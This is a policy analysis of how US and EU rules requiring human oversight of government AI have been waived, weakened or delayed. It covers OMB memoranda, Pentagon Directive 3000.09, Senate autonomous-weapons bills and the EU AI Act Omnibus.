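The loss of the notice requirement does the most damage, because the surviving appeal clause depends on people knowing that AI was involved. Suppose software at a federal disability agency finds that a claimant has recovered, and her payments stop. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell her that AI had led to the decision and how to contact someone about it. Under M-25-21, she still has a right to human review of an "AI-enabled" decision when appropriate, but the agency no longer has to tell her that AI was involved. Benefits law will usually still give her notice of the decision and an appeal, but she may go through the whole appeal without knowing to ask how the software reached its finding.

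The choice of a human alternative had a more visible use in the example PYMNTS, a news site on payments and commerce, gave in 2024: air travellers could decline the Transportation Security Administration's facial recognition without losing time. Dropping the clause need not end that practice, since other guidance may separately require agencies to offer a choice when they check identity by biometrics. The clause was the least strict in M-24-10, because an agency could waive it by showing that the human service would be less fair or that providing one would cause the agency undue hardship.

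There is a reasonable case for dropping the opt-out, because a standing right to a human alternative obliges an agency to keep enough staff for everyone who asks, and those people may still end up in a slower queue. In the announcement by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI. That argument applies to the opt-out and some of the paperwork, but it is a much weaker explanation for OMB's removal of the notice requirement, which an agency could meet by adding a sentence to a letter it already sends.

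M-25-21 is firmer than its predecessor in a few places. Its appeal clause covers AI that affects safety as well as rights. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, a reviewer who did not help develop it must comment, and a named individual must then sign an acceptance of the risk. Much as under the British rule on benefit computers, that person approves the system as a whole rather than its individual decisions. M-25-21 also makes clear that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, so an agency cannot escape the rules by having an officer click "approve" if the software's output is still a principal basis for the result.

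### The waiver

Each agency head picks a senior official as Chief AI Officer. Under M-25-21, this officer may waive any of the minimum practices for a specific AI application, including human review and oversight. The officer must coordinate with other officials and find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in that setting, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB carried this wording over from M-24-10 almost unchanged.

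The first ground suits a machine that has to act faster than a person can, such as an automatic shut-off valve, which would protect nobody if it waited for an official's approval. The second ground is about the agency's convenience, although "unacceptable" and "critical" set a fairly high bar if somebody enforces them. An agency could cite a backlog, as in the disability case, and the official who decides whether that is a good enough reason works for the agency.

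The officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB. The officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the system or its setting changes significantly. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with the reasons, as far as law and policy allow, or state publicly that it has none.

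All of these controls either come after the decision or operate inside the agency. OMB learns of a waiver but does not have to approve it. The Chief AI Officer may certify the same waiver any number of times. M-25-21 also makes that officer responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, so the same person is charged with getting systems into use and with deciding whether a safeguard is too burdensome.

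Besides its waiver, M-24-10 had a stricter exception, an extension of up to one year that only OMB could grant and that OMB committed not to renew. Drafters who must allow exceptions would do better to copy the extension than the waiver, because it requires approval from outside the agency and it expires.

A waiver removes only the memorandum's requirement. If a statute gives a disability claimant a hearing before an official, the Chief AI Officer cannot waive that hearing. The waiver matters most where only the memorandum required human review.

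The compliance date passed on 3 April 2026. M-25-21 does not require OMB to publish a government-wide count of waivers, so evidence of what followed is spread across the agencies' separate summaries and their annual inventories of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually, which gives readers a list to compare the waivers with. The Department of Defense does not have to list its individual uses, and the rules on high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

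Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because agencies have two easier ways to avoid the requirements. One is to decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. M-24-10 reserved that decision to the Chief AI Officer, who had to base it on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets "an appropriate agency official" decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, though the agency must still publish a summary of the decision.

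An agency can also avoid the required practices by running a system as a pilot. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot and keep a central record of the certification, which the agency does not have to publish. M-25-21 says that pilots must be limited in size and length but sets no maximum for either. An agency with no waivers is therefore not necessarily following every practice, since it may be running its riskiest system as a pilot.

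In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, a memorandum on buying large language models. It sets conditions for vendors and leaves the oversight, appeal and waiver clauses of M-25-21 unchanged. The OMB director can amend those clauses by signing a new memorandum, so anyone relying on one should first check for a newer memorandum.

### Why OMB wrote a replacement

Trump revoked the order behind M-24-10 and could have had OMB withdraw the memorandum the same week. He did not, partly because two statutes are written on the assumption that such a memorandum exists.

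The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed during his first term, requires OMB's director to issue a memorandum that informs agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, recommends ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, and identifies best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency must then publish a plan for following the memorandum, or declare that it does not use AI and does not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for a decade, so M-25-21 calls for new plans until 2036.

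The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 lists what OMB must consider when it writes the guidance, including the principles in an order on trustworthy AI that Trump signed in December 2020. The Act also requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but only for five years, so the requirement lapses in early 2028 unless Congress extends it.

OMB describes M-25-21 as a memorandum that the 2020 act required. Withdrawing M-24-10 without replacing it would have put OMB in breach. But neither act mentions a human decision, a human reviewer or a right of appeal to a person. Congress required OMB to have a policy and left nearly all of its content to OMB, so OMB could drop the opt-out and the notice without breaching either statute. OMB must also reopen the text every two years to update it.

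The legal duty cannot be the whole explanation. The 2020 act gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum, a deadline that passed in September 2021. OMB issued its first one two and a half years later, and no court or committee had forced it to act. An administration that wanted no policy could probably have gone without one for years.

The Trump administration probably kept most of the policy because it agreed with it. Brookings traces the approach to Trump's first term, when two of his orders called for trustworthy AI, attention to risk and public inventories. Biden had left the December 2020 order in force, and M-25-21 cites it repeatedly. Agencies also need some central rules to buy and deploy AI quickly, because their lawyers are reluctant to approve a system when nobody has defined what is acceptable. The appeal clause was part of a framework that both parties had helped build, which probably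 protected it better than either statute did. The clauses that OMB dropped outright came from the Biden administration, as did the detailed duties on equity and discrimination, which OMB cut heavily.

### The national security memorandum

Neither OMB memorandum covers AI used in national security systems. Biden dealt with those in National Security Memorandum 25, which he signed on 24 October 2024. Among other things, a framework issued with it barred agencies from letting AI make the final determination of a person's immigration status, and from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These prohibitions came closer to true requirements for human decisions than anything in M-24-10.

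NSM-25 and its framework were also at risk from the start of Trump's second term, when Order 14148 told the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend within 45 days which ones the president should rescind. That deadline passed in early March 2025, but NSM-25 stayed in place until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the new memorandum directs the security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes certain Biden-era restrictions. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would naturally include the framework.

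Edwards summarizes the new memorandum under four themes: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, systems should be reliable, steerable and controllable. Accountability prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. As she describes them, none of the four themes requires a person to make a particular decision, and an agency can meet the demand for controllable AI with a system that nobody is controlling when it acts.

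NSM-25 lasted 589 days, longer than either Order 14110 or M-24-10, although no statute required it. The White House had a deadline for revising M-24-10 but none for replacing NSM-25, which probably explains the difference better than NSM-25's contents do. A rule can last a long time because nobody urgently needs to replace it, but that is a poor reason to expect it to last much longer.

### Whether a president must follow an order that is still in force

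So far each president has changed the rules openly, in text anyone could read. It is less clear what happens when a president leaves an order in force but acts against it.

An executive order binds the president's subordinates while it stands. It cannot limit the president, according to a secret opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, disclosed this view in December 2007, after reading the office's opinions on the second President Bush's surveillance programme and having parts of them declassified. The opinion held that a president who departs from an order has no duty to issue a new one, and has not violated the order but "has instead modified or waived it".

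The order that concerned Whitehouse, Executive Order 12333 on intelligence, required a human decision. It allowed certain surveillance of Americans abroad only if the Attorney General had determined in each case that there was probable cause to believe the target was an agent of a foreign power. Whitehouse objected that, under the law at the time, this order was the main protection those Americans had. If the office was right, the president could drop the requirement without telling anyone, and the public and Congress would still see it in the Federal Register.

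The office's reasoning is hard to fault on the question of consent. The president issued the order without anyone else's consent and can depart from it the same way. Requiring a formal revocation would constrain the president little, because one line is enough. But the reasoning leaves out the effect of secrecy. An executive order is protected mostly by the reaction of Congress, journalists and the officials concerned when a revocation is published, and a secret waiver gives them no chance to react. In 2008 Congress responded to this particular problem by requiring a court's approval before the government targets Americans abroad for this kind of surveillance, so the president could no longer decide the matter alone.

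Courts, by contrast, can hold an agency to its own regulations. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. The regulations told the board to use its own discretion. He alleged that the board was only carrying out a decision the Attorney General had already made, because the Attorney General had circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" with his name on it before the board ruled. The Attorney General was the board's superior and could have rewritten the regulations to make the decision himself. The Supreme Court held that he could not dictate the result while the regulations remained in force, and that the man should have a chance to prove his allegation.

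Under the *Accardi* rule, an agency must follow its own regulations until it changes them. The rule closely fits requirements for human decisions because the regulation in *Accardi* was such a requirement, and the alleged breach was that the people named to decide had not really decided. When the case went back to the trial court, the board members testified that they had reached their own conclusions. The trial judge believed them, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand in 1955. It is difficult to prove that officials complied in name only when they say they used their own judgment.

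The Court came close to applying the rule to a president in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The Attorney General had issued a regulation that gave the Watergate special prosecutor independence, including the power to contest the president's claims of privilege. Nixon argued that a dispute inside the executive branch was his to settle. The Court held that the regulation bound the executive branch until the Attorney General amended or revoked it, which he had not done. The decision concerned a department's published regulation, so it does not directly contradict the Office of Legal Counsel's view of a president's own orders. It does show that a president cannot ignore a regulation just because a subordinate could repeal it.

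OMB specified in memorandum M-25-21 that the document governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. Trump's orders carry a similar clause. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), IRS agents had recorded a taxpayer offering a bribe, but they had not first obtained the Justice Department approval that the agency's internal manual required. The Supreme Court allowed the recordings as evidence, partly because neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval. A claimant who never received the human review described in M-25-21 would face the same objection.

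An agency that wants to be bound by its promise of human review can therefore adopt the promise as a regulation. It normally has to publish any repeal, and until it does, a claimant can hold the agency to the regulation. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a president can depart from an executive order without publishing anything.

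## Turning a directive into a statute: human judgment over the use of force

Since 2012, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a written rule about human judgment and weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department's leaders could have withdrawn this internal directive at any time, but it survived the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations with one major update, in 2023. Within one week in June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it and a Senate committee voted to put its main requirements into a statute.

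### What the directive requires

The 2023 text requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, though people often describe it as keeping a human in the loop. In 2018 the US government told UN talks on autonomous weapons that "appropriate" was flexible and that human judgment did not require manual control of a weapon. It said human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon could be enough. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to hunt for tanks in a marked area for one hour may therefore satisfy the directive,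 even though nobody looks at any particular tank before the drone fires.

Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship.

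The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Deputy secretaries also signed both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, so the official who can waive the review can also rewrite it. Since the defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress has required the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The committees may therefore learn of a change only after it has taken effect, and they have no vote on it.

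### The order to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded NSM-25, gave the department 90 days from 5 June to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not require the department to keep or drop the phrase about human judgment. It mentions human oversight only in a criticism of America's competitors for having little regard for it.

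The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so people would still hold authority at every level. This protects commanders' positions better than human judgment about targets, because a general can authorise a weapon that picks its own targets and still be in the chain of command.

A revision could keep the directive's wording on human judgment and still remove the senior review for some weapons by changing the definitions. The review applies to autonomous weapons and generally not to semi-autonomous ones, so a weapon redefined as semi-autonomous would no longer need it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating those definitions over a wholesale rewrite.

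Congressional Democrats worried that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June about the risk of a hurried revision. He asked how the department would protect people if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

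### The dispute with Anthropic

Part of the pressure for a statute came from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The military used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out using its model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either, but insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

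A contract for "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. The main rule on autonomous weapons was Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon could rewrite by itself, so a statute was the obvious next place to look for a limit. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. It covers both of Anthropic's concerns and adds nuclear launch. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also links the Senate committee's provisions to the dispute. The legislation had other causes too. Members of both parties had tried in 2023 to bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, and the wars in Iran and Ukraine had made military AI hard to ignore.

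NSPM-11 took the Pentagon's side. It directs the security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An agency head may make an exception for up to a year but must personally report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. OMB's waiver of human review under M-25-21 has no time limit. An agency therefore faces stricter terms for keeping a disfavoured supplier than for waiving human review of a benefit decision.

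### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9. Congress has passed such an act every year for more than sixty years, so legislators usually use it to enact military rules that would not get time on the Senate floor as separate bills.

The committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This goes further than the directive, which only requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment. The text would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

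The text would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets. The department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The text would also write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing.

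The committee's draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, which may explain why the Republican majority accepted the language on human judgment into the base text. The Arms Control Association traces most of that language to a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats on defence, and substantial parts to one by Mark Kelly of Arizona. Kelly introduced his bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 4 June. He later voted against the defence bill as a whole because of its cost and the president's conduct of the war with Iran.

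Staffing is one weak point. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office by two-thirds. A smaller office would probably test fewer weapons or test them less thoroughly.

### The HALO Act and the AI Guardrails Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4697 on 8 June. Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is S. 4113. The entries below for her bill follow Congress.wiki's (2026) unofficial summary, and those for the committee's bill follow the Arms Control Association's account.

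| Subject | Committee text (S. 4784) | HALO Act (S. 4697) | AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | A designated commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | No autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a waiver |
| Waiver | Writes into law the directive's review process, which the Deputy Secretary can now waive | None, but fixed exceptions | Secretary alone, in writing, for up to a year, renewable |
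| Reporting | A central record of failures and near misses | Half-yearly reports to Congress naming each fielded system that does not comply | Five-day notice to Congress of waivers and major changes |
| Enforcement | Testing and the senior review | Use of a system must stop if the Secretary cannot attest that it complies | Written certification by the department |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch or detonate | No removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision | AI may not control a launch |

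The HALO Act has the firmest wording on who decides, but its definitions weaken it. The "designated commander" is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general far from the fighting rather than the lieutenant monitoring the weapon. The department may also name one commander for a whole "class of engagements". A general could then approve a class of strikes in advance and be legally accountable for all of them without considering any individual strike, so compliance would be only nominal.

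The bill is stricter on the machine itself. A system must wait for the commander's review if it encounters an unauthorised target or before it expands its area. If an unmanned weapon loses its communications, it may not select new targets that no authorised operator has chosen. The Pentagon can test a particular drone against that rule much more easily than against the word "appropriate".

Schiff's bill has no waiver, but it exempts cyber operations, unarmed platforms, systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, and defences against incoming missiles when there is no time for a person to authorise each shot and no foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring anyone. Any workable rule would need the missile exception. The exception for target identification is more troubling, because a person who approves a bad target list may exercise judgment honestly and still kill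 the wrong people.

Enforcement of the HALO Act would depend on the Secretary of Defense. The act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Secretary would then have another 180 days to review every covered system already in use. The department must "immediately cease all use" of any system that the Secretary cannot attest is compliant. But the repair plan that the Secretary sends to Congress at the same time must include any "operational or national security justification" for continued use. Pentagon lawyers could argue that Congress would not have asked for a justification unless continued use was possible. A drafter who wants noncompliant systems to be shut down without exception should delete the justification requirement.

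The AI Guardrails Act takes the opposite approach and allows a waiver with controls. The Secretary has to sign it personally, whereas the directive assigns waivers to the Deputy Secretary. The Act also requires notice to Congress within days. Some waivers require evidence that the AI's error rate is no higher than the documented human rate. This condition will get easier to meet as the technology improves. Human error in combat is also poorly documented, so the department would have some freedom to choose the baseline. If a person should decide because somebody must answer for a death, an error rate is the wrong test for waiving the requirement.

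### Nuclear launch

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 states as US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This policy statement does not forbid anything. The committee's text would add a categorical ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

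Section 1638 concerns the officers who carry out the president's order, while the committee's ban concerns the decision itself. Neither directly addresses the information that reaches the president beforehand. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning, and an AI system might have already judged whether the attack was real, ranked the options and drafted the briefing. The president would still make the decision, as the ban requires, but might have no independent way to check the system's conclusions. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill on 2 June to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt that ban.

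The HALO Act comes closest to covering the information a president relies on. It would forbid removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President", including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The language closely follows the prohibition in the framework to NSM-25, which Trump had rescinded three days before Schiff introduced the bill. But another section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from all of the bill's prohibited uses. Early-warning software and briefing assistants are not weapons, so on a literal reading the exemption removes much of what the nuclear clause was meant to cover.

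A ban on AI making the launch decision is probably the most durable provision in any of these bills, because no president is likely to want to give that decision away. It would also change the least. Restrictions on AI in warning and targeting would constrain what the military may want to do, so they would need more protection.

### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its own defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that eight days earlier the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to end debate on taking up the committee's bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also reports that negotiations were under way. Unless both chambers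 pass a final version before 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the next Congress starts again.

The fate of the human-judgment provision depends on larger disputes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names total defence spending as the hardest to settle, followed by whether and how Congress should respond to renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the committee, expected the policy bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

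The two chambers also began from different positions. The House bill requires the department to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. A compromise along those lines could let the department write the rule, with Congress setting little more than a deadline. Greenberg Traurig does not list the human-judgment text among its examples of unresolved differences, but that is weak evidence that the negotiators have settled it.

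If the bill expires, supporters may do better next year. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, and he co-wrote the bill that the committee's text largely follows. Democrats will control both chambers. The president could veto a new bill, but the one Trump veto that Congress has overridden was of a defence authorization act.

### What codification would change

If the directive's rule became a statute, a deputy secretary could no longer change its text without an act of Congress. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress. Codification would prevent quiet revisions but would do much less to prevent waivers and reinterpretation.

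NSPM-11 shows how easily a president can reopen the directive, and a statute could set a minimum while leaving the department free to be stricter. There are still reasonable arguments for leaving the rule in a directive. The department can tighten a directive within days of an accident, whereas Congress may need a year, and the administration's wish for annual reviews is reasonable because the technology changes so fast. Commanders also have their own reasons to avoid weapons they cannot control, which may be why the directive has lasted.

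The rule would be easier to undo than an ordinary statute because its opponents could try every year in the defence bill. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has hundreds of sections, including one on combat boots and another on buying cut flowers. Next year's bill could include a single line loosening the definition of an autonomous weapon, and most members would vote on the package without noticing it.

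Congress can use this bill to constrain a president for years. Four sections on the same list extend the bans on spending money to move prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay or close the base. Congress has renewed bans of this kind since 2011, and they are a large part of why Obama's closure order failed. They work because they cut off money for a specific act and because enough members have cared to renew them. None of the human-judgment provisions described here cuts off money in this way.

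Codifying the directive would not settle what "appropriate" means. Courts generally presume that when Congress borrows a phrase, it also adopts the phrase's settled meaning, so the department could argue that the statute confirms its flexible reading. "Ultimate human responsibility" is no clearer, since a commander can be responsible for a strike that no human chose. The committee's text also requires systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the department can rewrite. The HALO Act avoids that problem by tying its standards to two policy documents as they stood on 1 January 2025.

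How much judgment a person exercises depends heavily on the software and the pace of work. The military uses Maven, a system built by Palantir, to analyse intelligence and evaluate targets. *The New Yorker* found that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it, according to Small Wars Journal. During the Iran war, a missile killed 175 people, most of them young girls, at a school near a military base. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven had targeted the school because nobody had updated a database. If he is right, human involvement did not prevent the disaster. The committee's requirement to keep records of target selection would help investigators establish what the operator saw, but requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" might not have prevented the strike.

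A statute that copied the directive's waiver would let the Deputy Secretary skip the senior review in wartime, when the department most wants to field new weapons and can most easily claim an urgent need. Slotkin's version would at least require notice to Congress, although the Secretary could renew the waiver each year for as long as the war lasted.

An administration under pressure may also ignore a duty to notify Congress. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Guantánamo prisoners in exchange for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted. The exchange soon became public, but if the Pentagon failed to report a waiver for a classified weapon, Congress might not find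 out for years.

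## Delay by legislation: the human-oversight duties of the EU AI Act

The senators who wanted a statute requiring human judgment over weapons were trying to prevent the department it would bind from changing the requirement. The European Union had already put human oversight of civilian AI into legislation. Its AI Act requires people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties were due to apply to public bodies from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a second regulation came into force that postponed the duties by sixteen months without changing their wording.

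### What providers and public bodies must do

The Act divides responsibility between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. An agency that buys software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Many are ordinary government work, such as deciding who qualifies for public assistance or whose payments should stop, assessing asylum applications, and judging the reliability of evidence in police investigations.

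Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any result and bring the system to a safe stop. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build some of them into the software and leave others to the deployer.

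Under Article 26, a public body that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system has become dangerous. People have a right to know when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This requirement is similar to the notice that OMB dropped from the American rules in 2025.

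These duties do not require a person to make any decision. A disability agency that lets software end payments could plausibly comply with both articles by giving a trained officer the power to reverse any termination, even if the officer only watches a summary on a screen and opens none of the files. The claimants might have a separate complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR.

A regulator might take a stricter view, since Article 14 requires effective oversight, and conclude that nobody can effectively oversee terminations without reading some of them. The amending regulation adds Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must write guidelines, so Commission officials will have a large say in how much review is enough.

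The Act comes closer to requiring a human decision in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 26(10) bars the police from basing a decision that harms a person's legal position solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage. Article 5 has a similar bar for live facial recognition.

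### How the date moved

The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once, and this one was part of a larger package on digital regulation. Legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old one arrived, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rest of the package, including changes to data protection law, is still under negotiation.

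Two committees of the European Parliament approved a draft on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Negotiators for Parliament and the member governments hoped for a deal in late April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to Annex I, the Act's list of safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The last obstacle therefore had little to do with officials' use of software. The two sides reached a deal early on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

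Parliament passed the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre-right, the Socialists, the liberals and the Greens mostly voted in favour, and the Left was the only group in which most members voted against. Three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions. Of the 73 French members who took part, 57 abstained. In *AI Omnibus*, Szczepanski (2026) saw growing political divisions despite the comfortable majority.

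The vote is a poor measure of support for the delay, because the same text banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A member who wanted the oversight duties to start on time had to vote against that ban too, or abstain.

The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June at a meeting of employment, social, health and consumer ministers, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it came into force three days later. EU laws come into force twenty days after publication unless they set another date. On that timetable the Omnibus would have come into force on 13 August, and the oversight duties would have applied for the eleven days before that.

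The original Act took almost five times as long.

| Step | AI Act | Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council adoption | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
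| Days from proposal to entry into force | 1,198 | 250 |

The comparison is a little unfair, since the first law had 113 articles to negotiate and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. But the difference in difficulty matters for durability, because legislators who disagree about what oversight should mean can still agree to postpone it, and changing the date takes only one line of text. The Omnibus had to pass through the same institutions, under the same voting rules, as the law it amended.

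OMB's director needed ten weeks and one signature to postpone the American rules by the same sixteen months. The EU's higher threshold made its delay slower to enact and more public, but no shorter.

### What the delay covers

The Omnibus amends Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets the timetable. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to AI in products covered by Annex I. The delay covers Article 14, which is in Section 2, and Article 26, which is in Section 3. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 5, which is in Chapter II and has applied since February 2025. The rule on police use of live facial recognition is therefore already in force, but the matching rule for recorded footage is delayed.

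A transitional rule in Article 111 will make the delay much longer than sixteen months for many public bodies. High-risk systems already on the market or in use when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The original Act set the same final deadline, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off for existing systems from 2 August 2026 to the new application dates.

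Benefits software that first went into service in November 2026 would have had to meet Article 14 from its first day under the original text. Under the text as amended by the Omnibus, it can run unchanged until August 2030, nearly four years later. The preamble to the European Union regulation extends this rule to each "type and model" of system, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off can go on selling identical copies afterwards on the same terms. An agency could therefore buy a program in 2029 that was not designed for human oversight and use it for more than a year.

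How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors update AI products constantly. Replacing the model inside a benefits program looks significant on any ordinary reading, but the vendor has an interest in calling it maintenance.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Under the new text, they only have to take measures that support such understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level of it in any individual. Article 26 will still require overseers to be competent and trained when it applies. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's main provision on whether officials understand the AI systems they use.

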